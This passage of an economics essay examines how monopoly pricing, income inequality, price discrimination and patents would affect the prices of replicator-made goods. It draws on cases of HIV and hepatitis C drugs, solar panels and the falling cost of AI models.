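Here *c* is the marginal cost of a coat and *a* is the price at which nobody buys, in this case $100. Profit is zero when *P* equals *c*, because the company earns nothing on each coat, and zero again when *P* equals *a*, because it has no customers. It is highest exactly halfway between the two:

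*P* = (*a* + *c*) / 2

When a coat costs $20 to make, the company charges $60. If a replicator cuts the cost to $1, the price falls only to $50.50. The price drops by half of what the company saves on each coat, so coats would still sell for $50 even if they cost nothing to make.

Another kind of demand gives a very different result. The elasticity of demand, *ε*, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. It changes along a straight line, but suppose it is the same at every price. Raising the price by 1 percent earns the company another 1 percent of *P* on each coat. It also loses *ε* percent of its sales, each of which brought in a profit of *P* − *c*. The gain and the loss balance when *P* = *ε*(*P* − *c*), which gives

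*P* = *cε* / (*ε* − 1)

The formula applies only if *ε* is above 1, since otherwise the monopolist could always earn more by raising the price. If *ε* is 2, the monopolist charges twice its cost, so when the cost falls from $20 to $1, the price falls from $40 to $2.

| | Price when cost is $20 | Price when cost is $1 | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing sellers | $20 | $1 | 95% |
| Monopolist, straight-line demand | $60 | $50.50 | 16% |
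| Monopolist, constant elasticity of 2 | $40 | $2 | 95% |

Elasticity is unlikely to stay constant over such a large fall in price. With an elasticity of 2, a price 20 times lower means sales 400 times higher, but someone who bought one coat a year would not buy 400. Demand for most physical goods probably stops growing long before that, and then a monopolist has no reason to keep cutting the price. Boldrin and Levine (2005) note in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* that a monopolist with no costs would sell almost unlimited amounts for almost nothing if demand were elastic at every price. Monopolists do not do this, but Boldrin and Levine warn that this does not prove demand is inelastic, because real sellers have some costs and limited capacity.

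Rivals make a company's demand more elastic, because its customers can go elsewhere. The economists Bornstein and Peter (2026), in *IneQuality*, model companies that sell similar but not identical goods. In the simplest version, a company's markup is

*σ* / (*σ* − 1) + [1 / (*σ* − 1)] × [*B* / (1 − *B*)]

where *B* is its share of customers and *σ* again measures how readily buyers switch between companies. If *σ* is 3, the value Bornstein and Peter use for the United States, a very small company charges 1.5 times its cost. A company with half the customers charges twice its cost, and one with 90 percent charges six times its cost. Two equal rivals would therefore sell a $1 coat for about $2, so even fairly weak competition could pass on most of a large fall in cost.

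### Rich and poor buyers

Inequality can make a monopolist ignore most of its possible customers. Suppose ten rich people would pay up to $200 for a coat and ninety poor people would pay up to $5. A replicator makes each coat for 10 cents. If the monopolist charges $200, it sells ten coats and earns $1,999. To reach the poor buyers, it would have to charge everyone $5, which would earn it only $490. So ninety people go without a coat, although each would pay fifty times what it costs to make.

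Cheaper production cannot solve this problem. If coats cost nothing to make, the company would earn $2,000 by serving only the rich and $500 by serving everyone. Economic growth might not solve it either. The philosopher Pogge (2023), in *Pharmaceutical Patents and Economic Inequality*, argues that patents would keep excluding people from medicines even if every income in the world doubled or quadrupled, because sellers would raise their prices. If everyone would pay twice as much for a coat, the company would earn $3,999 by serving only the rich and $990 by serving everyone. Without that increase, it would serve the poor buyers only if each of them would pay more than about $20, or if there were about 400 of them.

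The company could also charge the two groups different prices, which economists call price discrimination. The table compares its choices.

| | Rich buyers pay | Poor buyers pay | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high price | $200 | They don't buy | $1,999 |
| One low price | $5 | $5 | $490 |
| A different price for each group | $200 | $5 | $2,440 |
| One price just under $20 | Just under $20 | They don't buy | $199 |

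With price discrimination, everyone gets a coat, but each buyer pays as much as the coat is worth to them, so the company takes the whole gain. A poor buyer who pays $5 is warmer but has $5 less to spend on food. This is progress under a measure of absolute poverty that includes warm clothing, even though the buyer would have been about as happy to keep the money.

Price discrimination works only if the company can tell its customers apart and stop them from reselling. If poor buyers could resell their $5 coats to rich buyers, nobody would pay $200. A company that sold designs for home replicators might find this easier than a coat shop, because it could license each design to a single machine.

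Suppose a tailor still makes coats the old way and sells them for $20. Nobody will pay the replicator company more than that, so $20 is its limit price. If it charged just under $20, only the rich would buy, and it would earn $199. It earns more by charging everyone $5. The price falls from $200 to $5 because the company would lose its rich customers to the tailor if it charged more than $20, even if the tailor never sells another coat.

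The old method has to be fairly cheap to have this effect. If the tailor charged more than $49.10, the company would earn more by charging slightly less than the tailor and losing the poor buyers. The threat also weakens once the old workshops have closed, as Athey and Scott Morton warned.

Illegal copies can also limit the price a seller charges. *Dynamic Pricing of Genetically Modified Crop Traits* (Perrin and Fulginiti, 2001) considers farmers who would turn to pirated seed if the legal price exceeded a certain fraction of what the seed was worth to them. If that fraction were 40 percent, the monopoly price would fall to 40 percent of its usual level. But if some farmers always pirated and the rest never did, the price would not change, because the seller would have fewer customers but of the same kind.

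### The same drug in South Africa and Norway

A patented medicine can resemble the example of the rich and poor buyers, because it may have no substitute and usually costs little to make. In *An Economic Justification for Open Access to Essential Medicine Patents*, Flynn, Hollis and Palmedo (2009) calculated how a monopolist would price HIV treatment in South Africa and Norway. They assumed that production cost almost nothing, that the company charged one price in each country, and that patients paid for themselves, each spending up to 5 percent of their income. They also assumed that HIV was equally common at every income level, so each tenth of the population by income contained a tenth of the patients.

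In South Africa in 2000, the richest tenth of people had an average income of $29,626, more than 80 times the poorest tenth's $362. The richest group would therefore pay $1,481 a year for treatment and the poorest $18. The table shows what the company would earn by setting its price low enough to reach different shares of patients.

| Share of patients who buy | Price in South Africa | Revenue in South Africa | Price in Norway | Revenue in Norway |
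|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,481 | **$814.6 million** | $4,864 | $1.2 million |
| 20% | $396 | $435.6 million | $2,683 | $1.3 million |
| 50% | $92 | $253.0 million | $1,971 | $2.5 million |
| 80% | $46 | $202.4 million | $1,468 | **$2.9 million** |
| 100% | $18 | $99.0 million | $881 | $2.2 million |

The most profitable prices are almost the same, $1,481 in South Africa and $1,468 in Norway. But 80 percent of Norwegian patients could afford treatment, compared with 10 percent of South African patients. The company would have to cut its highest price by 73 percent to double its customers in South Africa, while a 70 percent cut in Norway would give it eight times as many.

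Flynn and colleagues repeated the exercise for twelve other countries. The most profitable price would reach 80 percent of patients in Finland and 60 percent in the United States, but only 10 percent in Brazil and Bolivia. In Peru, a company would earn about $3.1 million a year whether it sold to 10 percent of patients at $382 or to 40 percent at $96, so a small change in the distribution of income could determine whether another 30 percent of patients got treatment.

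The figures isolate the effect of inequality and do not describe what patients actually paid. Norway, for example, has public health insurance. Flynn and colleagues think more realistic assumptions would strengthen the South African result, because rich patients would probably spend more than 5 percent of their income on a drug they needed and HIV was somewhat more common among better-off people in cities. A good substitute would weaken the result, because its price would limit what the seller could charge. Cheaper manufacturing would not change the result, because the calculation already treats production as free.

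Charging each patient a different price could in theory bring treatment to everyone, but Flynn and colleagues doubt it would work well within a country. People would resell the cheap supplies, and discounts for government clinics would miss workers who earned too much to use the clinics and too little to pay the full price. They recommend compulsory licences, which let other manufacturers make a patented drug in return for a royalty. Such licences would change patent rules without redistributing income through taxes or transfers.

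They acknowledge that compulsory licences may weaken the incentive to invent, but argue that very unequal countries would give up little by using them. They compare two patterns of demand in which the drug is worth the same total amount to patients. The value lost because some people go untreated is half the company's profit when demand is a straight line, but about equal to the profit when demand is sharply curved, as it is in South Africa. Patients therefore lose about twice as much in the second case for each dollar that rewards invention.

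### Why a company might make its cheap goods worse

A company that cannot tell rich buyers from poor ones may still be able to charge them different prices by also selling a deliberately bad product. Suppose the coat company also offers a thin coat, which rich people value at $20 and poor people at $4. If the thin coat sells for $4, a rich buyer would gain $16 by choosing it, so the company can charge no more than $184 for the warm coat without losing rich buyers to the thin one. It earns $2,190 in total, more than the $1,999 it would earn by selling only to the rich.

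The company would earn less if it made the cheap coat nearly as good as the expensive one. If poor people would pay $5 for the cheap coat but rich people valued it at $100, the company could charge only $105 for its best coat and would earn $1,490. So it has a reason to sell poor customers a thin coat even if a warm one costs no more to make.

Bornstein and Peter describe several companies that have done something similar. Railway companies in 19th-century Britain carried third-class passengers in open wagons with wooden benches. The French engineer Jules Dupuit, who saw the same practice in France, wrote in 1849 that a roof would have cost very little and that the companies wanted "to frighten the rich" into buying better tickets. In 1991 Intel sold a cheaper version of its 486 processor with the part that did certain kinds of arithmetic switched off. In 2016 Tesla sold a car with a 75 kilowatt-hour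 battery that software limited to 60, and owners could pay to unlock the rest.

In Bornstein and Peter's model of the American economy in 2022, market power leaves low-income households 4.8 percent worse off than in an efficient economy and high-income households 2.0 percent better off. If companies could sell to the two groups separately, they would not need to make the cheap version unattractive, and each group would lose only 0.3 percent. Most of the harm to low-income households therefore comes from worse products.

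The paper also examines American grocery purchases in 869 product categories from 2007 to 2020. In the typical category, the largest company's market share was about 4 percent higher among high-income households than among low-income ones, and this gap was wider where a few companies dominated. The model predicts this pattern because, in the model, leading companies with few rivals make their cheap products less appealing. But the data do not show that companies made anything worse on purpose, and richer shoppers might prefer leading brands for other reasons.

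In the model, the rich gain partly because making worse goods for the poor frees labour to make better goods for the rich. That gain would mostly disappear if quality cost almost nothing, but sellers would still have the same reason to make cheap goods worse. For example, a household might own a machine that could make warm coats but be licensed to make only thin ones.

Rules on minimum quality may not help much. In 1844 the British government required each railway company to run at least one cheap train a day with seats and shelter for third-class passengers. The companies obeyed, but ran these trains slowly and at inconvenient hours. Competition protects buyers better, because a company that makes its cheap coats worse than necessary will lose customers to one that does not.

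### Paying for the design

Prices also have to cover the cost of design. Suppose a new coat costs $1,000 to design. If the company charged everyone $5, it would earn $490 from the 100 buyers and lose money, so nobody would design the coat. But it could cover the whole cost by charging the rich about $100 each and the poor 10 cents. Price discrimination can therefore help poor buyers a lot if something, such as competition from other designs, keeps the company from charging the poor as much as they would pay.

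In 1938 the economist Harold Hotelling proposed that industries with this kind of cost, such as railways, should charge only marginal cost, while taxpayers covered the rest. Doing the same for replicator designs would make goods very cheap, but it would count as redistribution. The Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023) explains the economist Ronald Coase's objection that unless customers paid the full cost, nobody would know whether a product was worth providing, and light users would subsidise heavy users.

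Coase preferred that sellers charge each customer a fixed fee plus the marginal cost of what they used, as many electricity companies do. Under Hanson's lifestyle packages, households would pay for designs in much the same way. The packages would suit households that made a lot of things, but for a household that needed only one coat, the fee might be more than the coat was worth.

### Would self-copying machines end the monopoly?

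A company that sells the replicators themselves faces another difficulty. Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, considered a monopolist selling something that never wears out. Suppose a replicator costs almost nothing to make, and the values households place on it are spread evenly from zero to $10,000. The monopoly price is $5,000, at which half of them buy. The company can then earn more by cutting the price to $2,500, at which half of the remaining households would buy, and more again by cutting it to $1,250.

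Households that expect these cuts will wait for them. If the company can change its price quickly, households won't have to wait long, so hardly anyone will pay $5,000 even on the first day. Coase concluded that the price would start close to marginal cost, because the company would be competing with its own future sales. Economists call this the Coase conjecture.

The argument is fragile, however. The company could keep its price up by leasing its machines, making them wear out sooner, or promising a refund to earlier customers if the price fell. *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture* (McAfee and Wiseman, 2008) shows that the result fails even if production capacity costs only a tiny amount, because a company that builds little capacity cannot flood the market later. *Differentiated Durable Goods Monopoly* finds that a company selling several varieties will eventually sell to everyone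 but need not charge the lowest possible price.

Seeds are the nearest thing to a self-copying machine that companies already sell. Perrin and Fulginiti study a new crop trait, such as resistance to a weedkiller, that stays useful for five years and is sold by a monopolist. The trait is worth up to $100 a year for each hectare, depending on the farmer. If farmers had to pay for it every year, the company would charge $50 a year. If they could replant their own seed but not sell it to others, the price for permanent use would start at about $88 and fall to $68, $52, $40 and $31 in later years. The company would then receive only about a quarter as much in total as it would from annual payments.

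If farmers could also sell the seed they grew, the company would do even worse. One grain of wheat can produce 30 or more, so if 3 percent of farmers bought the seed in the first year, they could supply all the others in the second. A farmer who expected free seed next year would pay only for the benefit of having it this year.

Unlocked copies of Freitas's nanofactory would multiply so quickly that a household might wait only about 11 days for one. A household that expected to get $10,000 worth of goods a year from the machine would lose about $300 by waiting, so it would pay little more than that to have one immediately.

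### Who would pay for the first machine

The first buyer might still pay a great deal, because that buyer could sell copies to everyone else. Boldrin and Levine use this point to argue that invention does not require monopoly. In their simplest model, anyone who buys a copy can immediately make and sell more. If each machine becomes *β* machines in every period, the first one is worth

*r*(1) + *βδr*(*β*) + (*βδ*)²*r*(*β*²) + …

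Here *r*(*k*) is the rent that one machine earns when there are *k* of them, and *δ* is the value today of a dollar received one period later. The formula adds up the rent from all the copies that will come from the first machine. An inventor can sell the first machine for this total, and will build it if the total covers the cost of inventing it.

Total rent can be high even when the rent on each machine is low. If the number of machines grows a hundredfold and the rent on each falls by 90 percent, total rent rises tenfold. But if the rent on each falls by 99.9 percent, total rent falls by 90 percent. The second outcome seems more likely once nearly everyone has a replicator, because most households would have little use for a tenth one.

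Boldrin and Levine give examples of sellers who earned money even though they could not stop others from copying their work. In the 19th century, American law did not protect English authors' copyright, and *A Christmas Carol* sold for 6 cents in the United States and about $2.50 in England. American publishers still paid English authors to receive their books before rival publishers did. In 2002 the software company Red Hat sold a package for $59.95 while two other firms legally sold copies of it for about $16, but Red Hat sold many more. It later gave that kind of software away and charged for a version that came with technical support.

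The price of *A Christmas Carol* shows how much buyers can gain when anyone may make copies. But American publishers could profit from a head start because rivals needed time to print the book. Boldrin and Levine accept that a head start is worth very little if copying becomes almost instant. A replicator company would then have to make its money from something else, such as repairs or advice. Some companies might decide that this income would not justify the cost of inventing the machine, while others would look for ways to stop people from copying it.

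### Leases, locks, patents and feedstock

US patent law already lets the makers of self-copying products stop buyers from copying them. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled against Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer who had bought soybeans meant for food, knowing that many would contain Monsanto's patented resistance to a weedkiller. He had grown eight crops from those beans and their descendants. The court held that the buyer of a patented product may use or resell it but may not make new copies. Otherwise, it reasoned, a patent would protect its owner for only one sale instead of twenty years.

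The same rule would probably make it illegal for a household to copy a patented replicator, although the court said its decision did not cover every self-replicating product. A replicator company would have more trouble enforcing the rule than Monsanto did, because it would have to find out what people were making at home rather than watch farmers' fields.

A technical lock needs less policing. Seed companies sell hybrid maize, whose offspring are too uneven to be worth replanting, and have developed "terminator" seeds that grow into plants with sterile seeds. A replicator could be built so that it cannot make another replicator, or so that it stops working if its owner misses a payment. Leasing depends on such locks, because a company can keep charging rent only if its customers cannot copy the machine and return the original.

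Evidence from farming suggests that these methods can work quite well. Ciliberto, Moschini and Perry estimate in *Valuing Product Innovation* that genetically engineered maize and soybeans produced gains of $5.18 billion a year in the United States from 2007 to 2011, and that seed companies kept 56 percent of them. Nordhaus estimated that innovators in general keep only 2.2 percent. The companies gained more from maize, and the farmers gained more from soybeans. This fits the theory, since farmers can replant soybeans if nobody stops them, but the two crops also differ in other ways.

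Farmers would probably keep more of the gains with weaker patents. Perrin and Fulginiti (2008), in *Pricing and Welfare Impacts of New Crop Traits*, calculate that if farmers could replant their seed and expected prices to fall, the seller would receive 11 percent of the possible benefit, while farmers and consumers would get about 85 percent. If farmers did not think ahead, the seller could get about 70 percent by starting with a high price and lowering it gradually. A 2002 version of their *Dynamic Pricing of Genetically Modified Crop Traits* found that the prices of engineered soybeans and maize were consistent with Coase's theory.

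A company could also give its machines away and charge a high price for the feedstock. The monopoly formulas would then apply to each kilogram of goods. If a household would pay up to $100 for a kilogram of clothing and demand fell in a straight line as the price rose, the feedstock might sell for about $50 even if it cost $1 to produce. Charging that much would be difficult with a machine like Freitas's, which runs on piped gas that many companies can supply. The company would have to make its machines reject ordinary gas, and anyone who got around that restriction could stop buying its feedstock.

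## Medicines, solar panels and AI: what happened when costs fell

Some goods already cost very little to make once somebody has invented them. This is true to some degree of pills, solar panels and AI models. How far their prices have fallen has depended mainly on whether competitors were free to make them.

### HIV drugs

In 2000 the combination of drugs that suppresses HIV cost more than $10,000 a year in rich countries. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a version for $350 a year. At the time, India granted patents only on ways of making medicines. As Pogge explains, an Indian company could therefore sell a new drug legally if it found a different way to make it.

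Other Indian manufacturers entered the market and the price kept falling. By 2023 the Global Fund, which buys medicines for poorer countries with donors' money, was paying less than $45 a year for a better combination in a single daily pill. The number of people taking HIV treatment rose from fewer than a million in 2000 to about 31 million by the end of 2023.

Competition alone would not have brought treatment to most of these people, because many could not have paid even $45. Donor governments paid for much of the treatment, through the Global Fund from 2002 and an American programme, PEPFAR, from 2003. Their large, regular orders also gave manufacturers a reason to build bigger plants, which lowered costs further.

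Some governments overrode patents with compulsory licences. Brazil issued one in 2007 for the HIV drug efavirenz and bought an Indian version for about 45 cents a pill instead of the $1.59 Merck had been charging.

Several companies may own patents on the ingredients of a combination pill, and any one of them can block it. The Medicines Patent Pool, which the health agency Unitaid set up in 2010, negotiates licences with the patent owners and offers them to generic manufacturers in one place. A replicator might need a similar pool, since a single machine could depend on thousands of patents.

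### A $84,000 cure for hepatitis C

The American company Gilead introduced sofosbuvir, a drug that cures most cases of hepatitis C, in 2013. Pogge reports a US price of $84,000 for a course of treatment, roughly 3,000 times the variable cost of making it, which implies a variable cost of about $28. Five years later, only about 7 percent of the 71 million people with the disease had received treatment. Most infected people had never been tested, so price was not the only obstacle.

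Egypt, which had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C infection, refused to grant Gilead a patent on its drug. Local companies made their own versions, and the price of a course there fell below $100. The government then offered tests to all adults and treated more than four million people for free. Malaysia kept the patent but issued a compulsory licence.

Gilead also gave generic manufacturers voluntary licences to supply some poorer countries, but the licences excluded most middle-income countries, including Brazil, China and Ukraine, where many of the patients lived. This fits the pricing theory, since a high price can be the most profitable where incomes are very unequal, as in Brazil.

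Most governments have rarely used their power to override patents. Pogge thinks they fear retaliation from drug companies and the United States, whose trade office keeps a list of countries it considers too lax about patents. A poor country without drug factories may ask another country to make a drug for it under a compulsory licence, but in twenty years the only country to do so was Rwanda, which got drugs from Canada.

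Pogge adds that a company selling a cure for an infectious disease has a reason to keep the price high, because untreated patients infect future customers. This incentive does not show that Gilead acted on it. Few goods that a replicator would make have this feature, since one person going without a coat, for example, doesn't increase other people's need for coats.

### Lenacapavir

Gilead's newer drug lenacapavir prevents HIV infection with two injections a year. ABC News' *Approval of cheap version of HIV-prevention shot raises hopes in low-income countries* (2026) gives the drug's US list price as $28,218 a year. On 2 November 2026 the makers and backers of a generic version announced that American regulators had approved it. The generic should cost $40 a year in 120 low- and middle-income countries. The US list price is about 700 times as high, and Gilead's patent keeps the generic out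 of the United States.

Dr. Reddy's, which makes the generic, has the inventor's permission, unlike Cipla in 2001. Cullinan (2026) reports in *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir* that Gilead, the inventor, gave six manufacturers royalty-free licences in October 2024. The FDA approved the generic only 16 months after Gilead's own product, whereas delays of a decade had been common. Unitaid and two partners gave Dr. Reddy's money and technical advice, so the $40 price may not cover the full cost of developing the generic.

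This is price discrimination between countries. Gilead gives up little by letting others supply places where few people could pay its price, as long as the cheap injections aren't resold in the United States. Poor patients do much better under this arrangement than poor buyers did in the coat example, where the monopolist charged them all that a coat was worth to them. Six licensees may compete to supply the injections, although regulators had approved only one of their products by November.

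Even at the generic price of $40 a year, someone has to pay for lenacapavir, and $40 is nearly two weeks' money for a person with $3 a day to spend. The Clinton Health Access Initiative, one of the partners, says about 20 million people need preventive drugs of this kind. Supplying them all with lenacapavir would cost about $800 million a year at the generic price and over $560 billion at the American list price. A donor might plausibly pay the first sum but not the second. The Global Fund's *Global Fund Prepares for Major Expansion in Access to Lenacapavir* (2026) describes plans to widen access once generic supplies arrive.

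The drug has so far reached only a small fraction of those people. Cullinan reports that more than 125,000 people in Africa have started on it. The first generic supplies have arrived in Zambia, and Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) notes that demand had far exceeded what Gilead could supply. Treatment also begins with tablets, and Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) warns that a lack of generic tablets could undermine the roll-out of the injections.

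### Which of these measures were redistribution

| | Price before competition | Price from generic manufacturers | What let them compete | Who pays for most poor patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Over $10,000 a year in 2000 | $350 in 2001, under $45 by 2023 | Indian patent law, then licences | Donors and governments |
| Sofosbuvir | $84,000 a course | Under $100 in Egypt | Egypt's refusal of a patent | The Egyptian government |
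| Lenacapavir | $28,218 a year | $40 a year expected | Gilead's voluntary licences | Mainly donors |

Most of what the last column describes is redistribution, because taxpayers at home or abroad pay for treatment that patients receive free. The patent decisions and licences in the fourth column do not count as redistribution. Pooled purchasing, in which several countries buy together to get a better price, counts only if someone other than the buyer pays.

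In all three cases, the drug's price fell mainly because of changes in who could make it, and poor people then got the drug mainly through public funding. That money would have bought far less at the old prices. With $45 million, a donor could treat a million HIV patients for a year at the 2023 price, but no more than 4,500 at the 2000 price.

Medicines resemble goods from a replicator in that the design is worth far more than the materials, but they are harder to copy. A generic manufacturer needs a factory, trained staff and a regulator's approval, while a household with an unlocked replicator would need only the design file. A patent on a replicated coat would therefore be harder to enforce than a patent on a pill. Patients also have less choice than most buyers, because a person with hepatitis C can't settle for an older product.

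### How to pay inventors without high prices

As Pogge accepts, high drug prices have a purpose, because companies would not spend billions on research if rivals could immediately copy the result. If all the world's health systems bought together, they could force the price of any existing drug down to almost nothing, but investors would then stop funding new ones. Any proposal to lower prices after an invention therefore has to address how it would affect investment in later inventions.

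In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that governments buy patents and let anyone use them. He suggested using an auction to estimate what a patent is worth, which is otherwise hard to know. If rival companies bid up to $500 million for the patent on a new drug, the government might pay the inventor $1 billion and put the drug in the public domain. It would pay more than the bid because a patent owner normally collects only part of an invention's value to society.

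Companies would have no reason to bid carefully if they never had to pay. So in a few cases, chosen by lottery, the highest bidder would have to buy the patent and could use it as usual. The inventor might still bribe a friendly company to bid too much, but that company would risk having to pay. Kremer's precedent was the daguerreotype, an early form of photography. The French government acquired the process in 1839 in return for pensions and published the details. Photographers adopted it very quickly.

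Pogge and the economist Aidan Hollis propose a different plan, the Health Impact Fund. A company that joined would sell its drug at about the cost of production. For ten years it would receive a share of a fixed annual fund in proportion to the health gains from its drug, and after that anyone could make the drug. The fund would not have to guess a drug's value in advance, and it would reward companies for finding and treating poor patients. But someone would have to measure health gains accurately, and large sums would depend on the result.

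Either plan could work for replicator designs, though the value of a better coat is harder to measure than that of a cure. Both would count as redistribution, as would Hotelling's plan to have taxpayers cover one-off costs. But a patent buyout needs only one payment per design. Twenty good designs for clothes, beds and pans could serve poor households for decades, so buying them would cost much less than paying those households an income.

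### Solar panels

The basic patents on solar panels expired long ago, so rival producers have not needed anyone's permission to compete. Many companies can make panels, and buyers care mostly about how much electricity they get for their money. Max Roser's article *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (2020) shows that the inflation-adjusted price of panels fell from $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 to 38 cents in 2019. The price fell by about 20 percent each time the world's total installed capacity doubled.

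Panel prices barely fell between about 2004 and 2008, because demand had outgrown the supply of polysilicon, the purified silicon from which most panels are made. The market price of polysilicon rose above $400 a kilogram in 2008. Its producers earned a scarcity rent until new plants opened and the price collapsed. Scarcity rents on land in central London can last longer, because nobody can make more land there.

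By 2024 Chinese factories could make far more solar panels than the world was buying, and panels sold in China for around 10 cents a watt. LONGi, one of the largest producers, lost about 8.6 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) that year after a profit of more than 10 billion yuan in 2023, and several of its main rivals also lost money. Buyers were therefore getting all the savings from the latest fall in costs, and the producers' shareholders were also covering part of the cost of the panels.

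Manufacturers can't sell solar panels below cost indefinitely. In 2025 the Chinese government began pressing manufacturers to stop selling at a loss and to close surplus plants. If they restrict supply together, prices could rise and some of the gain could shift from buyers back to producers. Even then, prices could rise substantially and panels could still be very cheap compared with 2008.

Subsidies helped start this process. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high payments for solar electricity, funded through customers' electricity bills, and Chinese local governments gave factories cheap land and loans. Competition led manufacturers to pass their savings on to buyers, but without the subsidies, costs might have taken much longer to fall.

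Like a replicator, a solar panel makes something useful for years at almost no extra cost. But the price households pay for a rooftop system has fallen much less than the price of the panels. In the United States, a system still costs around $3 a watt, most of it for installation, other equipment, permits and finding customers. If the panels were free, the system would be perhaps a tenth cheaper. Replicated building materials could likewise lower the price of a house only a little.

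### How fast AI is getting cheaper

AI models change so quickly that list prices are a poor guide to what buyers get for their money. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, therefore measured the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a difficult science exam for about $0.30 a question in January 2025. By mid-2026, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) puts the drop at 725-fold in under 18 months. Roodman and Bye calculate that the cost of a given level of AI performance is falling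 four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing did, and 18 times as fast as the cost of lithium batteries did.

Other researchers have found slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of test performance falls by 80 to 90 percent a year. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models, and found that prices fell by about 70 percent a year after adjusting for quality. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used the list prices of several hundred models and found a fall of about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

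| Estimate | What it measures | Approximate fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed test score | 92% |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given test performance | 80–90% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prices on one marketplace, adjusted for quality | 70% |
| Zhu | List prices across the market, adjusted for capability | 40% |

The estimates cover different periods and measure different things. Roodman's figure applies to a buyer who has a fixed task and always switches to the cheapest model that can do it. Zhu's is closer to the price change across all models on sale, including expensive ones whose buyers could have found something cheaper.

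Zhu also found no fall in the first seven months of 2026, and could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen at all. A task can be expensive even when the price per word is low, because some models use many more words. But the task data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Roodman's trend, so they can't show that Roodman is wrong.

Most of the decline in AI prices comes from new models, because companies rarely cut the price of an old one. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of spending on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and that newer models from rival companies take about four-fifths of what it loses. Few sellers of patented medicines face such rapid competition. An AI company may still do well, because the market is growing so fast. Among leading models still on sale after a year, the typical one earned only 8 percent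 less than before.

Switching is unusually easy for these buyers, since a developer can do it by changing one line of code. Large companies with long contracts probably move more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, leading models did not lose share in translation, perhaps because older models were already good enough.

AI resembles a replicator more closely than a pill or a solar panel does, because one model can do many different jobs and copying it costs almost nothing. But running a model still takes chips and electricity. Companies also keep their best models on their own computers, so customers pay for answers without getting a copy of the model. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download and run them. Many firms can sell access to the same open-weight model, which should push the price of access towards the cost of running it.

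### Whether the competition will last

Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, agree that AI companies now compete fiercely, but see forces that could leave only a few. Computing power, data and skilled staff all favour large companies, and a company with more customers can spread the cost of developing a model more widely. In an earlier version (2024), they warn that one firm could come to dominate the market, or that model developers could merge with their suppliers and customers.

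Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of a draft of the same study, cites estimates that Google spent $650 million to train its Gemini model and that the cost of the most advanced models doubles every six months. At that rate, a comparably advanced model would cost more than $40 billion three years later. Newcomers would also have trouble getting data, since 79 percent of major American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data collection.

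Goldstein and Salib reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that a rival doesn't need to match the most expensive model. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model in 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million. That figure leaves out the cost of earlier research, but later entrants can learn from that research without paying for it. Goldstein and Salib expect followers to stay about six months behind, which would limit how long a leader could charge a high price.

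They also think user data matters less than it did. Companies now improve their models largely by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, but another person's use of a chatbot does much less to improve yours.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Goldstein and Salib so far. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists six companies in the top group on Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. In March, their scores ranged from 1,424 to 1,503. Under the usual formula, people would prefer the top company's answer to the sixth's only about 61 percent of the time. But the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model had widened from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent.

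Companies have kept releasing cheap AI models. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, which anyone can download. Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent at ten times the cost, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026). Competition from Ergo limits what Anthropic can charge for work that Ergo can do, but Anthropic still has some freedom to charge more for other work.

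*The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, published by the International Center for Law and Economics on Truth on the Market, concludes that lasting market power and clear harm to competition "remain elusive". The centre had already argued against tougher enforcement in AI markets. Its conclusion is reasonable for the past few years, but Korinek and Vipra's warning is mainly about later years, so the absence of a monopoly today doesn't show whether they are right.

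Company accounts show how far the gains have gone to buyers rather than shareholders. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026). In the third quarter it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026). Goldstein and Salib attribute the losses of leading AI companies mostly to spending on research and growth, so the losses do not show that each answer sells for less than it costs to produce. But investors are paying part of the total cost for now, and they will not do so forever.

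Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026). Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario in which competition leaves four huge AI companies with profit margins of 1 percent and profits of $100 billion each in 2045. For Anthropic's shareholders to earn 8 percent a year until then without dividends, the company would have to be worth about $7.5 trillion in 2045, about 75 times that profit. So either its shareholders are too optimistic or AI will be much more profitable than in that scenario.

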